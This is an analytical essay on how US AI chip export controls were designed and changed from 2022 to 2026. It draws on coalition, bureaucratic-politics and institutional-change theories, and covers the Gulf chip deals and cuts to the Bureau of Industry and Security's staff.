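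The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the letter to Anthropic made the framework voluntary in name only. Its best evidence is the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. A company that has to wait for such approval is in much the same position as a license applicant. Still, the pressure depends on officials being able to repeat what they did to Anthropic, and a court could decide that they lack the authority.

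Developers also cannot look up the standard they have to meet. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) notes that in October outsiders still did not know which models it covers or who has access to it. Encryption exporters at least knew the permitted key length. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy 2026) proposes a similar approach for AI, in which officials would publish the threshold that triggers a review but keep their testing methods secret. That would bring back a published threshold, as in 4E091, though the new one could be based on hacking ability as well as computing power.

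The framework replaces weight controls only in part. It gives officials a chance to examine a model before anyone can use it, at home or abroad, which 4E091 never did. But nothing public indicates that the framework regulates where developers store their weights afterward or how well they protect them, and theft was the main reason for controlling weights. With 4E091 gone, the control list has no entry written for model weights. An American developer would no longer need a license to sell a copy of its best model to that Brazilian company, unless another control applied to the buyer or its plans.

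Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the voluntary system could be stricter toward American allies than the mandatory rule that BIS abolished.

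## Which coalitions and ideas produced the 2022 controls?

Several officials who designed the first chip controls had argued for such controls before joining the government. Some had worked at CSET, the Georgetown research center, and one had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to study how AI could strengthen American security. By 2021 they were working in the White House, and the October 2022 rule adopted much of what they had proposed. But the government was tightening controls on Chinese technology companies before any of them arrived. They may have shaped the policy or just supplied good arguments for something the government would have done anyway.

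### How a coalition changes policy

The political scientist Paul Sabatier developed the advocacy coalition framework to explain how ideas like these become policy. In a 2007 chapter in *Theories of the Policy Process*, Sabatier and Christopher Weible write that modern policy is too complicated for generalists, so specialists make most decisions in a field such as California's water policy. These specialists include researchers and journalists as well as legislators, agency officials and lobbyists. Those who share important beliefs and coordinate their work form a coalition, and a field generally has two to five coalitions.

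Sabatier divides beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs concern basic values, such as how far governments should interfere in markets, and people mostly acquire them in childhood. Policy core beliefs apply those values to a whole field. One example in export controls is the belief that the United States should hold back China's technology as well as improve its own. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as whether BIS should set a chip limit at 3,000 or 4,800.

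New evidence can change secondary beliefs but rarely changes policy core beliefs, because people discount evidence that conflicts with what they already think. Sabatier therefore expects learning to take a decade or more and to affect mainly the details. A major change also needs a shock, such as a new government, a recession, a disaster or a decision in another field. A shock can move public attention, money and official positions from one coalition to another, but someone still has to exploit it.

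A coalition whose members hold government positions can win without persuading its opponents. Sabatier lists placing allies in such positions among a coalition's main strategies.

### Control hawks and the "run faster" coalition

*Trading with the Enemy* (Meijer, 2016) applies a similar idea to American controls on military-related technology for China. Drawing on 199 interviews, declassified documents and leaked diplomatic cables, it describes two coalitions that opposed each other in the 1990s.

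The "control hawks" wanted to deny China technology that could help its armed forces. Meijer places them mainly in Congress, with some support in think tanks and among former and career Pentagon officials, according to *U.S. Export Controls Across Time*, Alter's (2025) review of the book. The "run faster" coalition also wanted to keep the United States militarily ahead. But its members thought strict controls would weaken the companies on which that lead depended, so they wanted to loosen many controls and outpace China.

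Their case also relied on the claim that the United States had lost much of its ability to restrict the supply of technology to China. Meijer found that this loss left it unable to contain China's technology as it had contained the Soviet Union's. If a Chinese buyer can get the same product from Japan, for example, an American ban costs American companies sales without protecting anything.

Companies also pushed for looser controls, mostly for economic reasons in Meijer's view. Alter objects that describing supporters of trade this way makes it too easy to accuse anyone who opposes controls of putting profits before security. During the Cold War, some American and foreign officials sincerely believed that more trade with communist countries would make the West safer.

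Alter also argues that the hawks never went away. During Meijer's research, the Commerce, State and Defense Departments all publicly supported loosening the controls, which was unusual. Defense Secretary Robert Gates's support made it much harder for hawks in Congress to resist the reform.

### The chokepoint argument

CSET's researchers challenged the "run faster" coalition's claim that the United States could no longer restrict the supply. China was investing tens of billions of dollars in chip factories, but those factories needed equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Without it, Khan and Flynn (2020) argued in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, China would find it nearly impossible to build or maintain advanced factories for the foreseeable future. The three friendly governments could therefore restrict the supply together,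 even if the United States could no longer do so alone.

CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* also addressed the commercial objection. It accepted that equipment makers would lose revenue at first, but predicted that they would recover as the United States and its allies built new factories to meet world demand.

If China could not make advanced chips, it would have to import them, and the exporting countries could decide who got them. CSET recommended barring exports of advanced chipmaking machines, but for the chips themselves it wanted only "targeted" controls on uses and users that threatened security or human rights. The October 2022 rule went much further, applying a presumption of denial to every Chinese buyer of the most powerful chips.

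CSET's published proposals therefore explain the equipment controls better than the chip controls. This fits The Wire China's report that officials started with equipment and later extended the plan to AI chips.

Two further beliefs probably led them from targeted chip controls to a near-ban. One was that military-civil fusion had made it harder to tell military buyers from civilian ones. Staff at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president, also assumed that AI's abilities would grow exponentially with computing power. On that assumption, a small restriction in 2022 would have large effects years later, and a civilian company's chips could matter as much as an army's.

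In Sabatier's terms, these officials kept their policy core belief that the United States should use its hold on the supply chain to limit China's AI, but changed a secondary belief about how to do it.

### From the think tanks to the White House

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), which interviewed 33 former Biden officials, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Jason Matheny, CSET's director, became a deputy assistant to the president, covering technology policy at both the NSC and the White House science office. Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. Chris McGuire, who had led research at the NSCAI, joined the NSC's technology team. Saif Khan, who coauthored the 2020 paper, and Ben Buchanan, another CSET researcher, also joined the administration.

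The Wire China reports that they already had orders to work on equipment controls during Biden's transition. McGuire and Chhabra led studies of where the supply chain was vulnerable and which legal powers BIS could use. By the summer of 2021 the NSC's most senior members had approved a strategy paper, and by late 2021 an initial plan was ready. The United States was preparing to use the foreign direct product rule against China, and at a Christmas party that year Sullivan reportedly asked why it would not use the rule against Russia too. It did so when Russia invaded Ukraine two months later.

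Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy, because he got Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate. A former Commerce official said that he and his colleagues used the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

President Biden told his staff to "use a scalpel" on the chip controls and keep them narrow, but to "go for the jugular" in the broader economic and technological competition with China. Banning only the most powerful chips, but for a whole country, could satisfy both instructions, so they are poor evidence for why officials chose one limit over another.

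Treasury officials opposed the plan. They doubted that the United States could slow China down and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned the same way. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Biden sided with the NSC because he thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. But the dispute made the rollout more cautious, and officials decided to update the controls about once a year as chips improved.

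### Why October 2022?

Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China, but BIS did not publish them until October. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the delay to high-level debate and industry lobbying. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands were also moving slowly, and officials hoped both would restrict their own companies' machines.

Officials acted when they did partly because Nvidia was preparing to make the H100 in large numbers, and they wanted to move before Chinese companies could buy it. They also wanted to act while China's own chipmaking was still weak.

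On August 2, Nancy Pelosi, the House speaker, visited Taiwan. Over the following week, China sent almost 200 aircraft into the island's air defense zone and fired missiles into the surrounding waters. One official told the Carnegie Endowment that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". Another told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response, but that the military exercises had made it clearer that they needed to act quickly.

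On August 26 the government privately told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the A100 and H100 to China and Russia. The news came out on September 1, and for weeks critics attacked a policy they had seen only in part, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The government issued the full rule on October 7, without Japan or the Netherlands. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said that month that Washington was willing to act alone "as a down payment" while the talks continued.

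The H100 is the most convincing of these triggers, because it gave officials a deadline and the first restriction named it. The Taiwan crisis probably made the decision easier, because NSC officials had expected the controls to damage relations with China, and by August those relations were already bad. But the crisis cannot explain the plan, which officials had drafted about eight months earlier.

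### Do the old coalitions still exist?

Meijer's division fits the 2022 dispute only loosely, because the people who wanted to deny China chips also wanted the United States to run faster. Two months before the rule, Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52.7 billion for making chips in the United States. Estevez described the whole policy as "impediment over here and run faster over there". CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* had already proposed combining measures to "protect" American technology with measures to "promote" it.

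The opponents of strict controls had also changed their argument. Treasury officials shared the older coalition's doubt that controls could stop China, but they wanted sales to continue partly because China's dependence on those sales would give Washington leverage in negotiations. Nvidia and Trump's adviser David Sacks later made a commercial version of this argument, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) accepts that it has some merit.

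Khan and Flynn also wanted China to depend on foreign chips. They would have withheld the machines China needs to make its own, whereas Nvidia would keep China dependent by selling it chips. Estevez rejects Nvidia's approach. He told The Wire China that China usually learns a technology, undercuts foreign sellers and then takes over the market.

Sinkkonen and Haar divide the debate differently in *The United States, China, and strategic Technologies*, which applies Sabatier's framework to the Biden years and finds three coalitions. One favors continued engagement with China, another wants to use strategic technologies as weapons in the rivalry, and a third wants to separate the two economies only in selected areas. They conclude that the third was dominant. This matches Biden's instruction to use a scalpel, but Chhabra and his colleagues are hard to place because a near-ban on the best AI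 chips was both selective about products and a weapon in the rivalry. Sabatier defines a coalition as people who share beliefs and work together, but Sinkkonen and Haar used media reports and documents, which are better evidence of beliefs than of cooperation.

Some officials, such as Raimondo, do not fit neatly into any coalition. In 2023 her department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip about as good as the A800, but she supported extending the controls to more countries. In December 2024 she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand", although she had spent two years pressing allies to tighten their own rules.

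The two sides' descriptions of each other fit Sabatier's theory more clearly. He calls the tendency to see opponents as more powerful and malicious than they are the "devil shift". An NSC official described Nvidia's lobbying as a "scorched-earth campaign", and five people told The Wire China that Nvidia's representatives dismissed supporters of the controls as dumb or uninformed. Either side could be partly right about the other.

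### Did the ideas cause the policy?

The first Trump administration's actions are the best evidence that rivalry with China had already made the controls likely. That administration restricted sales to Huawei, put the chipmaker SMIC on the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to keep the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines out of China. Estevez sees "a continuity of action between Trump One and Biden". Under Biden, even Treasury officials distrusted China, and the agencies agreed that some controls were needed but argued about how far to go.

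The work's early start also supports this reading. If Biden's team told the CSET researchers during the transition to prepare equipment controls, it probably already wanted such controls. Governments that have decided to confront a rival tend to hire people who know how to do it.

Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's 2025 plan for AI, told The Wire China that the stated aim of stopping the Chinese military was "a nice lie" and that the controls are really about economic competition. Ball had just left an administration that was selling chips to China, so he was not neutral. *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the more moderate claim that the 2022 rules deliberately blurred the line between military and economic aims.

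But rivalry explains the content of the controls much less well. Treasury and NSC officials faced the same rival and wanted different rules. Hostility to China also was not enough to make the earlier restrictions effective. When the Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, companies kept supplying it from outside the United States, arguing that their goods were not American exports. Officials closed much of that loophole in 2020. McGuire says that he and his colleagues then saw a chokepoint in the supply chain and the legal tools to exploit it.

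The ideas probably contributed most by giving officials a reason to think the controls could work. Estevez says that before each major control, officials asked whether it was likely to work, "or are we kidding ourselves?" The "run faster" coalition had long argued that unilateral controls would fail. The chokepoint research suggested that these controls could be an exception, and the theory about computing power indicated which chips mattered. Without these ideas, Biden would probably still have tightened the controls, but perhaps by listing more companies and restricting more machines, as Trump had done.

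Much of this evidence comes from people with an interest in the answer, such as former officials who may exaggerate how much their own ideas mattered. The Carnegie Endowment's researchers warn about "self-aggrandizements" in their interviews. Gregory Allen, a CSIS analyst who was not part of the NSC team, also calls CSET and the NSCAI the two most influential institutions outside government on these policies, which is some support but doesn't show that their influence was decisive.

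Sabatier's framework explains how the ideas became policy better than it explains the timing. Under the framework, learning alone should have taken a decade, but the rule came only two and a half years after Khan and Flynn's paper. Treasury was never persuaded. The CSET researchers succeeded mainly because they got government jobs that let them write the plan, which is the route Sabatier describes for a coalition with allies in office.

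The shock he requires is harder to identify. The Taiwan crisis came after Biden's approval. The change of government in January 2021 counts as a shock and brought the researchers into office, but the outgoing administration had been moving in the same direction. Almost any decade contains an election, a recession or a crisis, so finding a shock afterward does little to confirm the theory.

A better test came in 2025, when the coalition lost those jobs while the rivalry continued. In April Trump fired David Feith, the NSC's senior director for technology, and the administration later closed the directorate that had designed the controls. By August officials were licensing the H20, and in January 2026 BIS opened the way for licensing the H200, which Estevez says he would not have allowed. We would expect roughly this if the strictness of the controls depended on who held those jobs. But the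 administration had restricted the H20 the same month it fired Feith, and it left the 4,800 limit in place, so exporters still need a license to sell H200s to China.

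## How do agencies and the president shape what is written?

Officials' preferences depend on their jobs as well as their beliefs. A commerce secretary hears constantly from exporters and a defense secretary from military commanders, so the two may want different chip limits even if they agree about China. The text of a rule then depends on how they settle the disagreement, or on whether the president settles it for them.

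### Positions and bargaining

Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) describes three ways to explain what a government does. The first, which people usually use, treats a government as one person choosing the best means to an end, as in the claim that the United States restricted chips to preserve its lead. The second, the organizational model, treats a decision as the output of large organizations that mostly do what they already know how to do. The third, the bureaucratic politics model, treats a decision as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs and unequal power.

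The bureaucratic politics model is best known for claiming that the positions officials take depend on the posts they hold. In an old dispute over the B-36 bomber that Allison cites, an admiral testified that the plane was a bad gamble with national security, while the secretary of the Air Force, which flew it, said it could destroy targets that ground armies might need years to reach. Both presumably wanted to defend the country, but each was responsible for a different part of that task and needed the loyalty of the people under him. Allison adds that procedures affect the outcome by determining who takes part and who acts first, and that the outcome may be one nobody intended.

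*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) challenges the bureaucratic politics model by asking why a president would need to bargain with senior officials whom he appoints and can dismiss. He may have to if they have allies in Congress or know things that he doesn't. But research cited in the paper found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view on it. The paper also points out that officials can share a goal but disagree about how to reach it, in which case we would expect them to argue about the facts before they trade concessions.

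### Who decides on a license?

BIS's *Part 750* sets out the public procedure for license applications. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. Energy is mainly concerned with nuclear proliferation, while Defense and State cover "regional stability", the main ground on which BIS controls advanced chips. An agency that sends no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection. If the agencies disagree, the dispute goes to successively higher levels of review.

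| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed | Days to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | BIS | 9 | |
| Recommendations | Each agency for itself | 30 | |
| Operating Committee | Its chair | 14 | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 5 |
| Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the commerce secretary | Majority vote | 11 | 5 |
| President | The president | | |

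These periods add up to 90 days, the limit for resolving an application or sending it to the president. A case can take much longer, because the 90 days exclude time BIS spends waiting for answers from the applicant, checking a foreign buyer or seeking assurances from another government.

The appeals process favors Commerce in small disputes. A Commerce appointee chairs the Operating Committee and normally decides alone, and an agency that wants to appeal needs the signature of a Senate-confirmed official (or someone acting in such a post). Few agencies will appeal over a routine shipment. At the next two levels, Commerce has only one vote and can be outvoted. Disputes over the Entity List follow the same process, according to BIS. Applicants learn the decision but not which concerns each agency raised, according to a former chair of the Operating Committee writing for the law firm Bass,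 Berry & Sims.

Part 750 covers applications, not the text of rules. BIS drafts most rules, so Commerce has some power to delay them or choose their wording. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explaining a delayed Entity List decision by saying "Commerce has the pen". But according to Bauerle Danzman, technology rules went through full review by the other agencies under Biden, so Commerce could not publish whatever it liked.

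### The 2023 argument over the A800

The agencies' disagreement over the October 2023 chip limit is a good test of the model because it was about a specific number. Four former officials told The Wire China that the debate lasted months. Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and the other three agencies and the White House rejected this. The details of the proposal come from only one person.

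Nvidia's A800 has a total processing performance of 4,992, above the limit of 4,800. To allow its export, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have had to raise that limit or keep the link-speed threshold that Nvidia had designed the chip to stay below.

Commerce promotes American exports as well as restricting them, so the model predicts that Commerce would want a looser limit than Defense and would lose with three agencies and the White House against it. The final rule, which extended controls to the A800, matches this prediction.

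Despite Commerce's defeat, the rule on paper still left room for a chip very close to the one Commerce had reportedly wanted to allow. If Nvidia had switched off 4 percent of the A800's computing power, the chip's TPP would have fallen just below 4,800 and its performance density to about 5.8. That would have put it in the second tier, and Nvidia could have shipped it to China after notifying BIS, unless BIS objected.

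This looks like a compromise between the agencies, but nobody has reported that they made one. Nvidia seems to have expected little from the notification route, since it designed the H20 to fall just below the second tier, with less than half of the A800's computing power.

Commerce's other positions fit the model less well. Secretary Raimondo supported several tightening measures, including extending the license requirements to more countries, which an agency interested only in sales would have opposed. A defender of the model could answer that BIS's mission also includes running controls that work, and that it is blamed for loopholes. In 2023, the Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee accused it of too often putting the commercial interests of individual companies before national security. But if Commerce's mission can explain both loosening and tightening, the model does not predict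 much.

Raimondo may also have wanted a looser limit because of her beliefs about China, and if so, she would have argued for it from any department. A department can also reverse its position. Treasury officials opposed the 2022 controls, but their department helped write the stricter rule of November 2026, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It would help to know what Commerce's career engineers recommended in 2023 before Raimondo took a position. If they also wanted the looser limit, the department's mission would be a better explanation than her opinions.

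### Weaker agencies after January 2025

Agencies can bargain only if they have staff who know the subject and a place to meet, and in 2025 they lost much of both. *The Age of Kleptocracy* (Cooley and Nexon 2026) cites a report that the NSC had fewer than 100 people by July 2025, down from about 350 under Biden, and hosted far fewer interagency meetings. The State Department closed its office for critical and emerging technology the same month. According to The Wire China, BIS staff took no part in drafting the May 2025 controls on chip-design software.

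BIS also lost people. Its headcount fell by 101, or 19 percent, after 2024, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026. In the unit that writes rules and reviews applications, ten of the twelve most senior posts changed hands, and at least 15 licensing officers left. (The Wire China had earlier put the loss among policy and licensing staff at 30 percent or more.)

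Licensing also slowed. Chip companies waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licenses to ship to allies such as Canada and Japan, compared with 38 days for all applications in fiscal 2023. BIS processed about 25 percent fewer licenses in 2025 than in 2024.

A person familiar with the bureau blamed a 15 percent drop in applications and a 43-day government shutdown. Together these would roughly account for the decline, since 43 days is about 12 percent of a year and the two combined would cut the total by about a quarter. But the shutdown came in the fall, so it cannot explain the long waits before July, and some companies may have stopped applying because of the delays.

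Closer control by senior officials is another possible cause. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, insisted on the power to veto nearly every license, although his predecessors had rarely looked at individual ones, and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick often demanded the final say. The person familiar with the bureau denied the account of Lutnick's role and said that tighter control had not caused a backlog.

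Some of the decline may also have been deliberate. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that BIS granted only 16 new licenses for Entity List companies in the last three quarters of 2025, while penalties for violations rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million. BIS could evidently still punish exporters while it struggled to process their applications.

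Allison's organizational model explains the effect on the rules better than his bargaining model. Leaders can choose only what their organizations can carry out, and writing detailed technical rules takes experts. According to people familiar with the matter, career staff warned Kessler in 2025 that his rule on affiliates of listed companies would be hard to implement. He issued it anyway, China cited the rule when restricting rare earth magnets, and BIS soon suspended it as part of a trade truce. The person familiar with the bureau disputes that account, including the warning.

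A bureau short of experts can still approve deals one at a time, which favors companies with access to senior officials. When chip companies complained about delays, Kessler reportedly told them to call him to get a license approved. Jensen Huang of Nvidia went directly to Trump, as he had over the H20 chip.

### The Gulf agreements

In May 2025 Trump toured the Gulf and agreed to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy advanced American chips in very large numbers. BIS had required licenses to export such chips to either country since 2023. Biden officials had held back chips from the UAE because they feared China would get them, and they had pressed G42, an Emirati AI company, to give up its Huawei equipment.

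The new arrangement would let the UAE buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about 100,000 of them for G42, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). Saudi Arabia got a similar arrangement as part of a package that included a promise to invest $600 billion in the United States. That same week, BIS announced that it was abandoning the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have capped chip exports to both countries.

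The agreements left the license requirements in place but changed how officials would use their discretion, on terms that the governments kept confidential. Nazak Nikakhtar, who performed the duties of the head of BIS during Trump's first term, told Bloomberg that these case-by-case terms were more stringent than the country caps, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the terms.

In November 2026 BIS published a rule that treats the UAE separately. According to Holland & Knight, exports to the UAE need a license unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. Officials therefore choose which companies qualify for the UAE exception, while the exception for Malaysia and the other four countries added at the same time depends on the buyer's ties to the United States.

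Officials argued over the Emirati agreement before Trump announced it. The New York Times' *5 Takeaways From The Times's Investigation Into 2 Giant Deals Involving Trump* (2025) reports that some wanted to limit the sale because of the UAE's close ties to China. One was David Feith of the NSC, whom Trump fired in April on the recommendation of the activist Laura Loomer. David Sacks then gained enough influence to help overcome the remaining objections. Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy, also urged colleagues to complete the deal.

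The bureaucratic politics model explains little of this. Sacks and Witkoff got their influence from the president, not from a department with a mission to defend. Trump also did not need to bargain with Feith, because he could fire him. This is roughly what we would expect from Bendor and Hammond's objection when a president takes a close interest.

### Private gain or American technology?

Cooley and Nexon argue that the main purpose of Trump's foreign policy is to enrich the president, his family and his associates. They think most analysts wrongly assume that it pursues some version of the national interest. They use the term "transactional bundling" for packages that combine diplomatic concessions, investment pledges and private business, so that outsiders cannot tell what was exchanged for what. Bauerle Danzman applies the argument to chips. She adds that a president cannot easily trade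 away a security commitment that agencies have written into formal rules, so weakening those agencies leaves him freer to make deals.

The Emirati case is their strongest evidence. World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that the Trump and Witkoff families partly own. On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, it agreed to sell a 49 percent stake for $500 million. The buyer was an investment company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser. *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment* (Bruggeman and Brennan, 2026) reports that the first payment sent as much as $187 million to the Trump family.

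Shortly before the chip agreement, another firm that Tahnoon chairs, MGX, used $2 billion of World Liberty's stablecoin for an investment. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer typically invests the money backing the tokens and keeps the interest, which would be about $80 million a year on $2 billion at 4 percent.

Everyone involved on the American side denies a connection. A World Liberty spokesperson told Weiss (2026), in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*, that any claim of a link to chip policy was "100% false". The White House said that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that Witkoff did not participate in the chip negotiations. It did not dispute that Witkoff had discussed the deal in White House meetings and pushed colleagues to finish it. Sacks had ethics waivers for his work on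 the deal, and the White House said he had no financial interest in it.

The administration explains its policy by saying it wants the world to use American technology. Its AI plan of July 2025 calls for making American chips, models and applications the "gold standard" worldwide. Sacks argued that the fight against smuggling should not block legitimate sales to partners who accept reasonable security conditions. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the Framework in Biden's Defense Department, acknowledged part of this argument when he told The Wire China that restrictions can leave gaps in the market for Chinese companies to fill.

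Several facts support the policy explanation. About four-fifths of the Emirati chips were for buyers other than G42, and the administration abandoned the Framework for every country, including countries that had not invested in World Liberty. Bauerle Danzman herself reports that Commerce officials later cited the Gulf deals as a template when they asked South Korea to invest in American data centers in return for chips. That request looks like bargaining for domestic investment, with no obvious benefit to the president's family. But a wish to spread American technology does not explain why Witkoff took part in discussions about the UAE while his family's company was doing business with Emirati investors.

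The New York Times found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. This should count only slightly against the private-gain explanation, since Cooley and Nexon expect such bargains to be hidden, which also makes their argument hard to refute. They treat the weakening of agencies as a sign of corrupt motives, although a president who distrusted career officials might weaken agencies too.

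Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Bruggeman and Brennan that Trump might have made the same decision without the money, but that "we've got no way to know that". This may be too pessimistic, because the licensing files would show whether G42 got chips on easier terms than similar buyers with no ties to the president's family, and whether anyone overruled written objections from security staff. If both were true, private gain would be a much more likely explanation for the decision. It would be a less likely one if officials who knew nothing of the $500 million investment had recommended the sale under security conditions like those for other buyers.

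Messages between World Liberty, Emirati officials and the White House would be more direct evidence. IBTimes UK's *'Every President Has Had This Problem'* reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal has asked World Liberty and other organizations to provide records by January 4, 2027. His party takes control of Congress that month and gains the power to issue subpoenas.

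## Can theories of gradual change explain how the rules grew?

Officials who inherit a rule have to decide what to do with its text. The Trump administration had a good opportunity to start afresh in November 2026, when it was abolishing Biden's AI Diffusion Framework. But its new rule relied on a measure of computing power from 2023, classification numbers from 2022, country groups that BIS had drawn up for other purposes, and a legal device from 1959.

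### Path dependence

Political scientists use the term path dependence when an early choice makes later alternatives harder to adopt. Capoccia's *When do institutions “bite”?* describes a version in which people acquire skills, contacts, privileges and knowledge of procedures that are useful only while an institution lasts. The longer the institution lasts, the more they would lose if it were replaced.

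Exporters have trained staff to calculate TPP, chip designers plan products around the limits, and BIS's licensing officers know the system. A measure that also counted memory might track a chip's usefulness better, but all of them would have to adapt to it. When BIS wanted to limit memory speed in January 2026, it kept TPP and added a second limit.

Path dependence may also explain a gap in the 2023 rule. BIS extended the chip controls to countries in three existing groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:1 covers national security concerns and includes many former Soviet republics. D:4 covers missile technology and includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. An exporter therefore needed a license to send an H100 to Kazakhstan but not to Malaysia. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. BIS had to add those four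 by name in 2026. Officials may also have used the existing groups because they were reluctant to single out friendly countries.

Path dependence explains why rules stay the same better than why they change. Its proponents usually attribute change to outside shocks, such as a war, but BIS has revised the chip controls nearly every year.

### Two questions and four kinds of change

In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen try to explain how rules change without a shock. They start from the idea that rules distribute money and power, so somebody always has a reason to want them changed. These people get opportunities to change a rule because no rule covers every case, and because the people who apply it often didn't write it. In 1964, for example, Congress created a commission against job discrimination but deliberately made the law weak. Officials and civil rights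 groups then brought cases to court, and judges interpreted the law so broadly that it became one of the strongest of its kind in the world.

According to the theory, the form a change takes depends on whether defenders of the existing rule can block changes to it and on how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing it.

| Form of change | Can defenders block change? | Discretion | What the record should show |
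|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | Yes | Little | New provisions beside old ones that stay in force |
| Drift | Yes | Much | The same text, with a different effect because circumstances changed and nobody updated or enforced it |
| Displacement | No | Little | New text in place of deleted text |
| Conversion | No | Much | The same text, applied to a new purpose |

Opponents who cannot remove a rule can still add to it. European conservatives could not dismantle public pensions, so they added voluntary private ones, hoping these would gradually become more important. If enforcement is loose, opponents can also let a rule decay. Japan's ruling party kept its rural advantage for decades partly by not moving parliamentary seats to growing cities.

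When a rule's defenders are weak, opponents can replace it outright. But if its wording is loose enough, they can reinterpret it without having to replace it. American officials and judges did this with the Constitution's one-line clause on interstate commerce, using it to support labor rights in the 1930s and civil rights in the 1960s.

Mahoney and Thelen also describe the people who bring about each kind of change. "Parasitic" actors depend on a rule but exploit its wording in ways that violate its spirit, which weakens the rule unless its supporters repair it. Nvidia fits this description well, because its A800 chip complied with the 2022 rule while defeating much of its purpose. BIS repaired the rule a year later. Many such repairs would make a rule longer and more complicated even if nobody set out to expand it. But Mahoney and Thelen expect parasitic actors where enforcement is loose,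 whereas Nvidia exploited an exact limit of 600 gigabytes per second.

### From CoCom to ECRA

The United States began controlling exports to the Soviet bloc with the Export Control Act of 1949. That year it also set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) with allied governments. CoCom eventually included Japan and most of NATO. Its members met in Paris to agree on lists of banned technologies, but they never signed a treaty.

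Changes to CoCom's lists required unanimous agreement, so any member could block them, but each government enforced the lists itself. Mahoney and Thelen would expect drift under those conditions, and CoCom did drift in the 1970s. Lind and Mastanduno report in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that exceptions grew to thousands a year as relations with Moscow improved, and that some members ignored the rules altogether. After learning that French firms were selling advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold some too. The Soviet navy used them to make quieter submarine propellers.

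CoCom disbanded in 1994, three years after the Soviet Union collapsed. By then, governments worried more about the spread of missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to countries such as Iran and North Korea. In 1996 they formed the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members, including Russia. Its members share a list of sensitive goods, but the agreement names no target country, and each government makes its own licensing decisions.

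CoCom's replacement was a case of displacement. The theory can explain it, because a government that wanted to keep CoCom could not hold the other members to an informal agreement. But a simpler explanation is that CoCom's main target had disappeared.

Wassenaar is a better case for the theory. It works by consensus, which gives every member a veto, and it leaves licensing decisions to each government, so we would again expect drift. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Russia has obstructed updates to the list. The United States has responded by acting alone or with a few partners.

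The changes inside the United States are harder to classify. The Commerce Department created the Entity List in 1997 to warn exporters about foreign parties involved in weapons of mass destruction. In 2008 BIS added much broader grounds for listing, which was layering. Officials then used those grounds to list Huawei and the Xinjiang police, which looks like conversion because these uses were far from the list's original purpose.

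The export control statute of 1979 lapsed in 2001, and for 17 years presidents kept the Export Administration Regulations in force under a law meant for national emergencies. Congress replaced the old statute with the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) in 2018, but the new act kept the existing regulations in effect. This would count as displacement if we look at the statute, but the regulations hardly changed. ECRA has no expiration date, so opponents of the controls can no longer use a renewal vote to demand concessions.

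### Do controls tend to expand?

Jake Sullivan said the Biden administration was building a "high fence" around a "small yard", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Lind and Mastanduno argue that small yards tend to grow for three reasons, and they support each with evidence from the Cold War and from today.

One source of pressure to expand the rules is that civilian and military technology are hard to separate. A 1976 Pentagon report recommended controlling the know-how behind products rather than the products themselves. It even favored controls on ordinary computers, on the grounds that using them would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. China's policy of military-civil fusion now creates similar pressure to add companies and goods to the controls.

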